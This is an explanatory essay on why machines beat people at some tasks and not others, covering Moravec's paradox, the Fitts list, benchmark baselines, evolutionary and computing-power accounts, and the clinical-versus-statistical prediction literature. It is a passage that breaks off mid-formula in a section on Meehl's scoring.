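# Why machines outperform people at some tasks and not others

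## What is being compared, and how machines come to do tasks

Machines do some tasks much better than people and others much worse, and the split does not match what people find difficult. Computers overtook everyone at arithmetic in the 1940s and beat the world chess champion in 1997. For much longer, they could not cross a cluttered room or pick out a friend in a crowd, which people can do without studying. The best-known description of this pattern is Moravec's paradox: machines do well at what people find hard, such as formal reasoning, and badly at what people find easy, such as seeing and moving. How far that holds, and why it would, is still disputed, partly because the range of tasks machines do well keeps changing.

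Three tasks give a sense of the spread, and anyone can try them at home.

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and then a long addition. Most adults need several minutes, and many get a digit wrong. A laptop always gives the exact answer in well under a millisecond.

Outlining every cat in a photograph is easy for a person, if tedious, but for decades software could not do it reliably. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that takes a short phrase and outlines everything in a picture that fits it. The test images include street scenes, robot workspaces and plates of food. Models are scored out of 100 and lose points for sloppy outlines and for misjudging whether the thing is in the picture. SAM 3 averaged 49.6, while Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model of the time, averaged 8.3.

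An adult can fold a shirt in well under a minute without thinking about it. Cloth is difficult for a robot because it bends, covers parts of itself when folded and almost never lies the same way twice. BTPM (2022) reported a record of 30 to 40 garments an hour with 93% success, where earlier robots had managed three to six. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the robot company Sunday's account of its own trials, reports 99.1% success over 785 garments in homes new to the robot, at an average of 2 minutes 19 seconds each. That is about 26 an hour, so the newer robot is no faster than the 2022 record, but it succeeds more often and can handle a wider variety of rooms and garments.

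### Three routes to an ability

The laptop can multiply because an engineer wrote down the procedure. The advantage of written rules is that they apply to every case their terms cover, including pairs of numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. But somebody has to be able to state the procedure, and nobody has managed to state one that reliably recognizes cats in real photographs.

A machine can learn a task from examples, without anyone spelling out how to do it. A neural network is a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. To outline a cat in a photograph, the network converts the photograph to numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights through many layers, and produces an outline. Training software compares this outline with one a person drew, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make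 the error bigger or smaller, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can outline cats that were in none of its examples. Robots can also learn from examples. A visitor to the robotics company Physical Intelligence told Scientific American that somebody steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

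A machine can apply a learned ability only in conditions roughly like those in its training examples. Sunday trained its folding robot on different amounts of varied human data, then gave each version the same, less varied final training. The version with none of the earlier data succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With all of the earlier data, the robot succeeded 100% of the time in both. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but an 82-point gap is too large to be noise.

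The remaining method is reinforcement learning, or practice against a score. The system makes many attempts, something scores each one, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A chess program can learn this way from only the rules and the result of each game. Because it doesn't copy anyone, it can become better than any player it might have copied. But the system may need millions of attempts, so the score has to be quick to compute and need little computing power, and many tasks have no such score.

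Real systems combine these routes. A robot from the startup Sunday learned first from volunteers doing housework in sensor gloves, then by practising and correcting its failures on the company's test robots, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also combine methods. A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. Training on a vast amount of existing text sets the weights. Reinforcement learning then shifts them towards answers that score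 well, such as programs that pass their tests.

An encoder is a network that converts images for such a model, typically by cutting each image into small patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers like those used for words. The model then processes these image tokens alongside the text tokens, without access to any detail the encoder dropped. SAM 3 also combines words and pictures, but only to search an image for features that match a phrase such as "segment all ripe apples", as *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains.

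Many language models can also write a short program and have a computer run it, so that the computer does the task by following written rules. A language model may get a ten-digit multiplication wrong on its own but should get it right with a calculator. A comparison with people therefore needs to specify whether the model can use such tools.

### What "outperform" can mean

Most comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Headlines tend to leave out those conditions, which matter a lot.

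*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these baselines. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% in 2023, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised as their own. The best model at the time scored 39%, and models passed the experts within about a year. That result is fairly clean, but a diagnostic test by Nori and colleagues (2025) is harder to interpret. Their AI system got at least 80% of 304 published hospital cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, the physicians were generalists, and the rules barred them from using a search engine or asking a colleague, both of which doctors can normally do.

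Whether a machine outperforms people can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. Margondai and colleagues also give figures for ARC-AGI-2, a collection of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. A machine that scored 80% would do better than the typical attempt but worse than people as a group. Chess programs are usually compared with the best living player, and self-driving cars more often with an ordinary driver.

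The comparison also depends on what is measured. Accuracy is the usual choice, but measuring speed, cost or consistency can give the opposite result. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries looks capable if only its best attempt counts, even though it usually fails. Cost figures need particular care. Margondai and colleagues note that claims of models doing professional work a hundred times more cheaply count only the cost of running the model, and leave out the time people spend specifying the job and checking the result.

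A towel-folding robot shows how easily the choice of measure can change whether a machine or a person comes out ahead. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, with 68% of a human worker's throughput and, by the company's count, 99.5% success. Suppose, for illustration, that the worker folds 100 towels an hour for eight hours without a break.

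| Comparison | People | Robot | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100 | 68 | People |
| One worker's day (8 hours) against the robot's (18 hours) | 800 | 1,224 | Robot |
| The same 18 hours, with workers taking turns | 1,800 | 1,224 | People |

The robot overtakes the single worker a little before the twelfth hour. It would get about six of its 1,224 towels wrong, and whether that counts as accurate depends on how many the worker spoils. A laundry owner would probably compare the cost per towel instead of using any of the three rows.

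The time allowed can also reverse a result. In a comparison on AI research tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite, AI agents from 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved a great deal since, but results can still depend on the time limit.

### Fitts's list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered which jobs in a future air traffic control system should go to people and which to equipment. The ten psychologists drew up a list of eleven entries on what each does better, which engineers came to call the Fitts list. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) calls it "perhaps the earliest and most well-known attempt" at such a division.

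| People ahead in 1951 | Machines ahead in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
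| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Most items in the left-hand column are things nobody in 1951 could write rules for, and written rules were more or less the only way to get a machine to do a task. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a computer's rules of operation "must be built into the machine", and that it has only as much flexibility as its designer gave it. Their example of human perception was recognising your own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust. This is the cat problem again, and learning from examples has since solved a large part of it.

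*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents placed machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, reversing three of the list's entries. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured performance. Its result on memory is hard to dispute, but its result on perception looks a little early, given how badly a leading general model still outlined objects ten years later.

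Machines can now do a form of inductive reasoning too. Fitts and colleagues knew of no machine that could, but a network does it when it learns a general pattern from many examples. Machines now also outperform people at some kinds of judgement. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study in which AI beat people at forecasting which new ventures would succeed. Those forecasts could be scored against a clear outcome. Fitts and colleagues had in mind something closer to a controller's judgement in an unprecedented emergency, and a forecasting tournament is weak evidence about that. Improvisation probably has the best chance of staying on the human list, at least for physical work.

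The machine column has remained accurate for machines that follow written rules, but it does not automatically apply to machines that learn. A language model, unlike a calculator, may give different answers to the same question. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed counting the objects in an image, a very routine task, among the things that leading systems struggled with.

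Fitts and colleagues hedged their list by saying nobody could foresee what future machines would do. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### The position in late 2026

The usual word for machines' current abilities is "jagged". A system has a jagged profile when it mixes very strong and very weak abilities, judged against the mix found in people. People are uneven as well (most cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads), but their unevenness does not count as jaggedness because they are the standard of comparison. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 language models and found a general factor across ten benchmarks, meaning that models strong on one test tend to be strong on the others. Yet the same models struggle with tasks that people find trivial. The models therefore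 rank fairly consistently against one another across tests, and much of the jaggedness appears only when they are compared with people.

As of December 2026, the strongest models exceed the expert baseline on most written questions with a definite answer. They can now comfortably reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a version of Gemini reached in 2025. They also do long stretches of programming and office work, but less dependably. Robots are further behind, and their performance is very uneven. Margondai and colleagues quote a 12% success rate on real household tasks from earlier in the year. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, reports 56% for the company Figure's Helix 2.5 model across 30 unfamiliar homes in September, with 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys. The 12% and 56% figures come from different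 tests, so they do not show how fast robots are improving. Sunday's robot spent part of the autumn in 20 households and handled 1,860 garments, with no remote operator for 99.8% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. The 99.8% figure measures how rarely a person had to take over, not how many garments ended up properly folded.

Several kinds of evidence bear on why machines outperform people at some tasks and not others. Some studies compare people and models question by question to see whether the same questions are hard for both. Others test machines on tasks chosen because people find them easy, or measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Controlled experiments change one feature of a task and keep the rest constant, and related research compares how much experience people and machines need to reach the same level. Robot trials test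 machines in the physical world, and systems in public use, such as driverless cars, also test them with paying customers. Each kind of evidence can be used to check whether an explanation chosen beforehand would have predicted which tasks the machines did well.

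## Explanations from evolution and the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the paradox its usual form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT started work on a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that could build towers from children's blocks. It took them several years. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, describes the work involved. The vision programs had to find the edges of the blocks and recognise the hand itself, and when they worked badly the team added programs that checked by touch. Other programs kept the hand from bumping into things, planned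 the tower and confirmed that each step had worked. The robot also needed a way to avoid reusing blocks from the tower. Minsky came to think that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that people don't notice because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

The psychologist Steven Pinker shortened the lesson in 1994 to "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is catchier than Moravec's version but much broader, since Moravec was only contrasting perception and movement with intelligence tests and board games. Taken literally, Pinker's slogan covers every task, and it is false because tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines.

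### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's better-known explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it well tended to leave more offspring. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes Moravec's description of people as "prodigious Olympians in perceptual and motor areas", so good that they make the difficult look easy. Moravec thought reasoning seems difficult only because people have not mastered it yet.

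On this account, human performance is a low standard for a machine to meet in chess and a very high one in walking. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) still defends this view. It argues that playing chess far better than people do is not computationally difficult, and that people can't do it, just as they can't echolocate. The tasks that come naturally to people are those their ancestors needed to survive, which are not necessarily simple.

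### How much computing a skill takes

Moravec's other, earlier explanation concerns computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he compared human vision with the PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer of the day. He estimated that the visual system carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, each over a whole image of a million points. One such operation might subtract the local average from every point. The PDP-10 would have needed about 160 seconds for each operation, making it 1.6 million times too slow. After allowing for shortcuts, he lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of 100,000.

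*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extended the estimate to the whole brain. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. By Moravec's account, the computers available to most AI researchers from 1960 to 1990 stayed at around a million instructions a second, a thousandth of what matching the retina takes.

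The same machines could still outperform people at arithmetic because brains are so poorly suited to it. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) estimates that a person doing a long calculation ties up tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired as ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times as fast as early computers.

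*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, goes further and calls the paradox an illusion. If the demands of each kind of task are rated from 0 to 10, with each step meaning ten times more, people might find object recognition easy at level 8 and difficult at level 9. They might find symbol manipulation easy at 0.5 (about three items to keep track of) and very difficult at 1.5 (about thirty). If the two scales share a unit, the easy visual task takes about three million times as much work as the very difficult symbolic one. These invented numbers show how "easy" and "difficult" can describe a position within a narrow human range, and that range may fall anywhere on the machine's scale.

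John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disputed the computing argument as early as 1976. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then available. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

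The retina estimate is shaky too. The retina does much more than detect edges and movement, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. An estimate based on neural networks that predict the retina's output is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's, though Carlsmith is very unsure of it. His preferred method counts signals passing between brain cells and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, extrapolated from less than a square centimetre of tissue, falls inside that range.

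Moravec also used his account to make a forecast. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had reached the foothills by 1998 and would cover the peaks within another half century. Hardware has advanced roughly on his schedule, since a single AI chip now runs at a speed within the range of estimates for a brain. His predicted order has held up less well. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation years before any robot could reliably tidy a room, and computing power alone doesn't explain that gap.

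### What the genome can hold

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, tried to repair the evolutionary explanation. He thought Moravec had captured something important, but that a skill's age alone could not fully explain how machines compare with people. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do. Erdil therefore tried to work out what evolution could have contributed to a skill.

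He first compared the storage the brain's connections would need with what the genome can hold. The brain has around 100 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Storing the strength of each synapse in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can carry two bits, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes and Zador rounds up to a gigabyte, but the difference hardly matters here.) The connections therefore need more than 100,000 times the space available. Zador gets a bigger gap by counting only the bits needed to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, and doing so 100 trillion times takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

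Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have set the brain's connections the way training sets a network's weights. The genome has room for a general layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

Erdil then estimated how much computing that learning involves. Each synapse passes on one to 100 signals a second, and he treats each signal as roughly one arithmetic operation, so a hundred trillion synapses perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person reaches 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so reaching that age takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. With Carlsmith's wider range, the total would be 10²² to 10²⁶.

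By Erdil's estimate, leading AI systems in 2024 already used at least as much computing as this, and far more data than a person takes in. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they should have been better than people at everything. So where people remain ahead, the brain must be using better methods, which evolved. Erdil expects the best of these methods in skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, because natural selection is slow, and being better at it must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old but fails the second, since an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species do it badly. Human reasoning is too new to meet the first.

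Zador starts from nearly the same arithmetic but concludes that the genome holds compact rules for wiring the brain, which can encode a good deal of skill without listing every connection. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a newly hatched spider can hunt, which leaves little time for learning by any method. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

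Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether this could work. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits, and a second network, with about 2,000 weights, to generate the first one's weights. Using only the generated weights, with no further training, the large network read 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. With the weights compressed about a thousandfold, it still read 79% correctly. A small genome therefore doesn't rule out inborn skill. But the brain would need compression hundreds of times more severe than that, and reading digits is a very easy task. The network also learned to recognize pictures of clothing slightly more slowly when it started from the generated weights than from random ones.

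If Zador is right, Erdil's lifetime total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations leaves out much of what went into a skill such as walking, because the skill partly evolved over countless earlier lives. A robot that learns to walk from scratch would have to make up for everything evolution provided. Moravec's conclusion about old skills holds whether or not Zador is right.

### Why universal skills look easy, and what Erdil predicted

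Erdil adds an explanation of why the pattern surprises people. Strong selection on a trait over a long period leaves little variation among people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as the next person's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than the typical person, or than they are themselves. Chess therefore looks harder than speaking, and speaking harder than controlling one's muscles, which Erdil thinks is the exact opposite of the true order.

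If so, variation between people can be used to make rough forecasts of automation. The bigger the gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies this idea to US jobs, using variation in performance as a proxy for evolutionary refinement alongside other factors such as the amount of data. However, people also vary little at trivial tasks, which can be easy to automate. Almost everyone can tell whether a light is on, for example, but so can a sensor costing a few pence. Erdil offers the gap as one signal among many.

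His forecasts date from December 2024, so two years of evidence now bear on them.

| Work | Erdil's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | Right for mathematics, where models have proved famous open conjectures; less clear for open-ended research |
| Software engineering | Early | Right: models write much of the code at AI companies, though long projects are less dependable |
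| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Models produce all three in quantity, but there is no agreed measure of when they match good artists |
| Senior management, the parts done remotely | Partly early | Too little evidence to score |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Right so far: robots still fail at many household chores |

Erdil's predicted order of automation is good. He thought teaching and pharmacy, which need little dexterity, could be automated sooner than plumbing, so he did not expect all in-person work to be safe.

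Still, Erdil's correct predictions support the evolutionary account less than they appear to. Models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when he wrote. He also used a second principle, unrelated to evolution, that machines do better where they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Software has plenty of data and plumbing has very little, so data alone would predict the same order for those two. A better test is an old, heavily selected skill for which data are plentiful. Recognising objects in photographs is one, and machines became good at it in the 2010s, well before they could do research mathematics. Evolution may explain why object recognition took so long, but it would not have led anyone to expect it before research mathematics.

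### Whether the pattern is real

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenged the observation itself, arguing that nobody has ever tested it. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines. It would then check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines, but the sample is difficult to choose.

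Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is. Programmers deal with thousands of these, but nobody writes about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them because there is little progress to report. The third group, which includes playing football, is easy for people but hard for machines, and the fourth, which includes searching the web, is the reverse. AI researchers care about these last two groups. If they mainly think about those, their choice of tasks will produce an apparent paradox (a selection effect), whatever the full set of tasks looks like.

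To see how strong the effect can be, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each group, and researchers keep every mismatched task but only a fifth of the dull ones.

| Group | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for machines | 25 | 5 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, hard for machines | 25 | 5 |
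| Correlation | 0 | −0.67 |

A correlation runs from −1, where every task that is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, to +1, where every task is either hard for both or easy for both. For a table like this, it equals the product of the two matching counts minus the product of the two mismatched counts, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (easy for people, hard for people, easy for machines, hard for machines). The correlation is zero in the full set. Among the tasks researchers discuss, each total is 30, so it is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) ÷ 900, or −0.67. Someone who knew only the shorter list would think that tasks hard for people are usually easy for machines, and that tasks easy for people are usually hard for machines.

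The same filter can even make a positive correlation look negative. Suppose there are 40 tasks in each matching group and 10 in each mismatched group, which gives a true correlation of +0.6. If all the mismatched tasks are kept but only one in five of the matching ones, the correlation among the remaining tasks is −0.11.

Allen Newell, another founder of AI, suspected something similar before Narayanan did. Five years before *Mind Children*, Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition is difficult. He traced the belief to a split in the field in the 1950s, when researchers who worked with networks and continuous quantities took up recognising letters, speech and pictures, while those who wrote programs for manipulating symbols took up games, theorems and puzzles. Each camp had picked the tasks that best suited its methods, and the symbol camp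 regarded recognition as intellectually trivial.

The example proves only that selection could produce the paradox. Whether it did depends on how many tasks fall into each group, and nobody can count them because tasks have no natural boundaries. This is a problem for both Narayanan and Moravec. A fairer test has to start from a list made for another purpose, such as the occupations in a national economy, or stay within one subject.

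*CogToM* (2026) does the latter for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, believe and want. For each type of question, it compares how often two experts agreed on the answer with how often models got it right. The two figures were close for most types, so the models tended to get wrong the questions that the experts disagreed on. But on one cluster of question types, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged between 30% and 80%, scoring lowest on questions about perception. The paper presents this cluster as Moravec's paradox. Agreement between experts is only a rough measure of how easy a question is, but if we accept that measure, the paradox is an exception to the general pattern. Benchmarks of "easy" questions need the same caution. *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, started from questions that some model had already got wrong.

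A defender's best reply is to give up Pinker's slogan and keep Moravec's narrower claim. Choosing which tasks to discuss can change the proportions in the table, but it can't make a task hard for machines. Minsky and Papert picked block-building because they wanted a robot that could do it, not because earlier robots had failed at it, and the years of trouble surprised them. The mismatched group includes tasks that almost every small child can do but that well-funded laboratories failed to automate for decades. Those failures need explaining even if machines perform as expected on a thousand more ordinary tasks.

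Narayanan rightly stresses that the narrower claim is also less useful for forecasting. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips made object recognition much better. He warns that robotics could change as suddenly, and that anyone relying on the paradox for reassurance about manual jobs may be unprepared. The history of computer vision fits Moravec's computing argument rather well, since most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s and what was missing was largely processing power. It also counts against treating a skill's evolutionary age as a lasting barrier.

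### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan also objects to the idea that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec admired reasoning programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well when somebody has specified all the rules, as in chess, but fail quickly in other settings. Reasoning about a legal dispute or a research problem also takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan argues that reasoning can't be easy for machines if something it depends on is hard. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without other abilities such as common sense.

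Narayanan suspects that the real limits on reasoning are not biological. Legal reasoning, for example, lacks the quick score that lets a chess program learn by practice, because no one can give instant and accurate verdicts on millions of arguments. In medicine, existing knowledge limits how far a machine can reason. On this view, people and machines face the same obstacles, and Narayanan calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth.

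The proofs of 2026 have made that conclusion out of date for mathematics. They also count against Moravec's view that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. Zador similarly thought language and reason might come fairly easily once machines had the abilities of a mouse. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robots still struggle to put away toys, so machines evidently did not need a mouse's abilities first. A defender of Moravec can answer that the models picked up much of the older knowledge from the enormous amount of text in which people describe the physical world. That would explain how they acquired a fair amount of common sense without bodies, and it would leave Moravec's ranking of the skills intact.

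This supports Narayanan's distinction between closed and open settings more than it supports his general scepticism. A computer can check whether a proof is valid. Success at proofs is poor evidence that a machine can draft a law or run a company well, because people may disagree for years about whether the reasoning in those tasks was good.

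## Explanations from the task itself: rules, regularity, data, checking and common sense

Moravec and Erdil explain the pattern by how evolution shaped the brain. Many economists, psychologists and AI developers instead ask what makes a task suitable for a machine. They have proposed five main properties: explicit rules, regular patterns, plentiful examples, results that a computer can check, and little need for common sense. Most of these ideas came with predictions, some decades old.

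### Explicit rules

Economists call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit, programmed rules. The definition comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, and doesn't depend on how dull the task is. Their first example of a computer is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched into cards. Modern computers are much faster, but a conventional program still has to specify what the machine should do in every situation. Programmers could do this for much of bookkeeping and for monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, but not for driving through city traffic or reading handwriting on a cheque. Autor and colleagues therefore classed the last two as nonroutine, although most adults find them easy.

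Nobody could write the rules for some tasks because the people who do them don't know what rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules, which is a serious problem for programmers, who have to state them to a computer. Autor (2014) named this problem Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. It explains why computers could multiply long before they could organise a closet.

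An engineer writing rules for recognising a chair might start with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but stools have no back and some chairs have no legs. If those features were optional, the rules would also classify tables as chairs. Any schoolchild can recognise chairs better than these rules can, but can't explain how.

Polanyi's account picks out many of the same tasks as Moravec's, since people are least aware of their oldest skills. The two differ over new tacit skills, such as reading X-rays. Moravec's account suggests that this should be fairly easy for machines because our ancestors never needed to do it, while Polanyi's suggests that it should be hard to program because radiologists can't fully explain how they do it. Machines became good at reading medical images only once they could learn from examples, which fits Polanyi's account better.

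The rule account predicted well in the era of written programs. Autor and colleagues combined descriptions of what US jobs involved with employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more problem-solving and communicating. The change happened mainly in industries that were computerising quickly, and it was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. These figures measure what employers paid people to do, which isn't quite the same as what machines do better. Cash machines, for example, took over much of a bank teller's job even though they couldn't verify a signature or chat with customers.

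When engineers can't write down the rules for a task, they can sometimes automate it by simplifying the surroundings. In 2014, robots fitted windscreens on car assembly lines, where conditions hardly vary, but replacing a broken windscreen still required a technician. Amazon's warehouse robots carried whole shelves across a level floor to human workers, who picked out the items. Autor put Google's self-driving car of the time in the same category. It relied on maps that people had painstakingly prepared, and it handed control to its human operator when the road didn't match the map.

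Learning from examples was the more general solution, though Autor was unsure how far it would go. He found the learned systems of 2014 inconsistent, and he took seriously the worry that no number of pictures would teach a machine what a chair is *for*. A traffic cone looks a bit like a chair, but people can rule it out by imagining sitting on it. The worry turned out to matter less than it seemed. Learned systems now recognise furniture, read handwriting and drive paying passengers through cities. Autor and colleagues had given the last two as everyday examples of nonroutine work. A task with complete written rules is still a good candidate for automation, but a lack of rules no longer helps much in predicting whether a machine can do a task.

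### Regularity and feedback

A machine that learns from examples needs a pattern to learn, and psychologists had already worked out a version of this condition for people. Daniel Kahneman, known for demonstrating errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying experts whose judgement was excellent, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues (signs that reliably go with particular outcomes), and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

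Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses have seen a lot of sick babies. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Feedback can also be misleading. One physician in the early twentieth century was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was spreading the disease himself by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands.

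Learning machines need regular patterns much as people do, but the two perform differently where the patterns are faint. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. His formula scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five. Burgess also compared the formula, with a cut-off of ten, against two prison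 psychiatrists.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Formula | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" for difficult cases, while the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found the same thing on a larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and their advantage didn't depend on how experienced the experts were. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas did better in 63 of the comparisons and experts in eight, with no real difference in the other 65.

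The formulas were crude, and many of them used less information than the experts had. Kahneman and Klein credit them with two advantages. Statistical analysis can find cues too weak for a person to notice, and a formula always treats the same case in the same way. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained nothing that the clinician hadn't supplied, so the improvement must have come from removing the clinician's inconsistency.

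Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because of how Meehl kept score. Each forecaster gets the average

(1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

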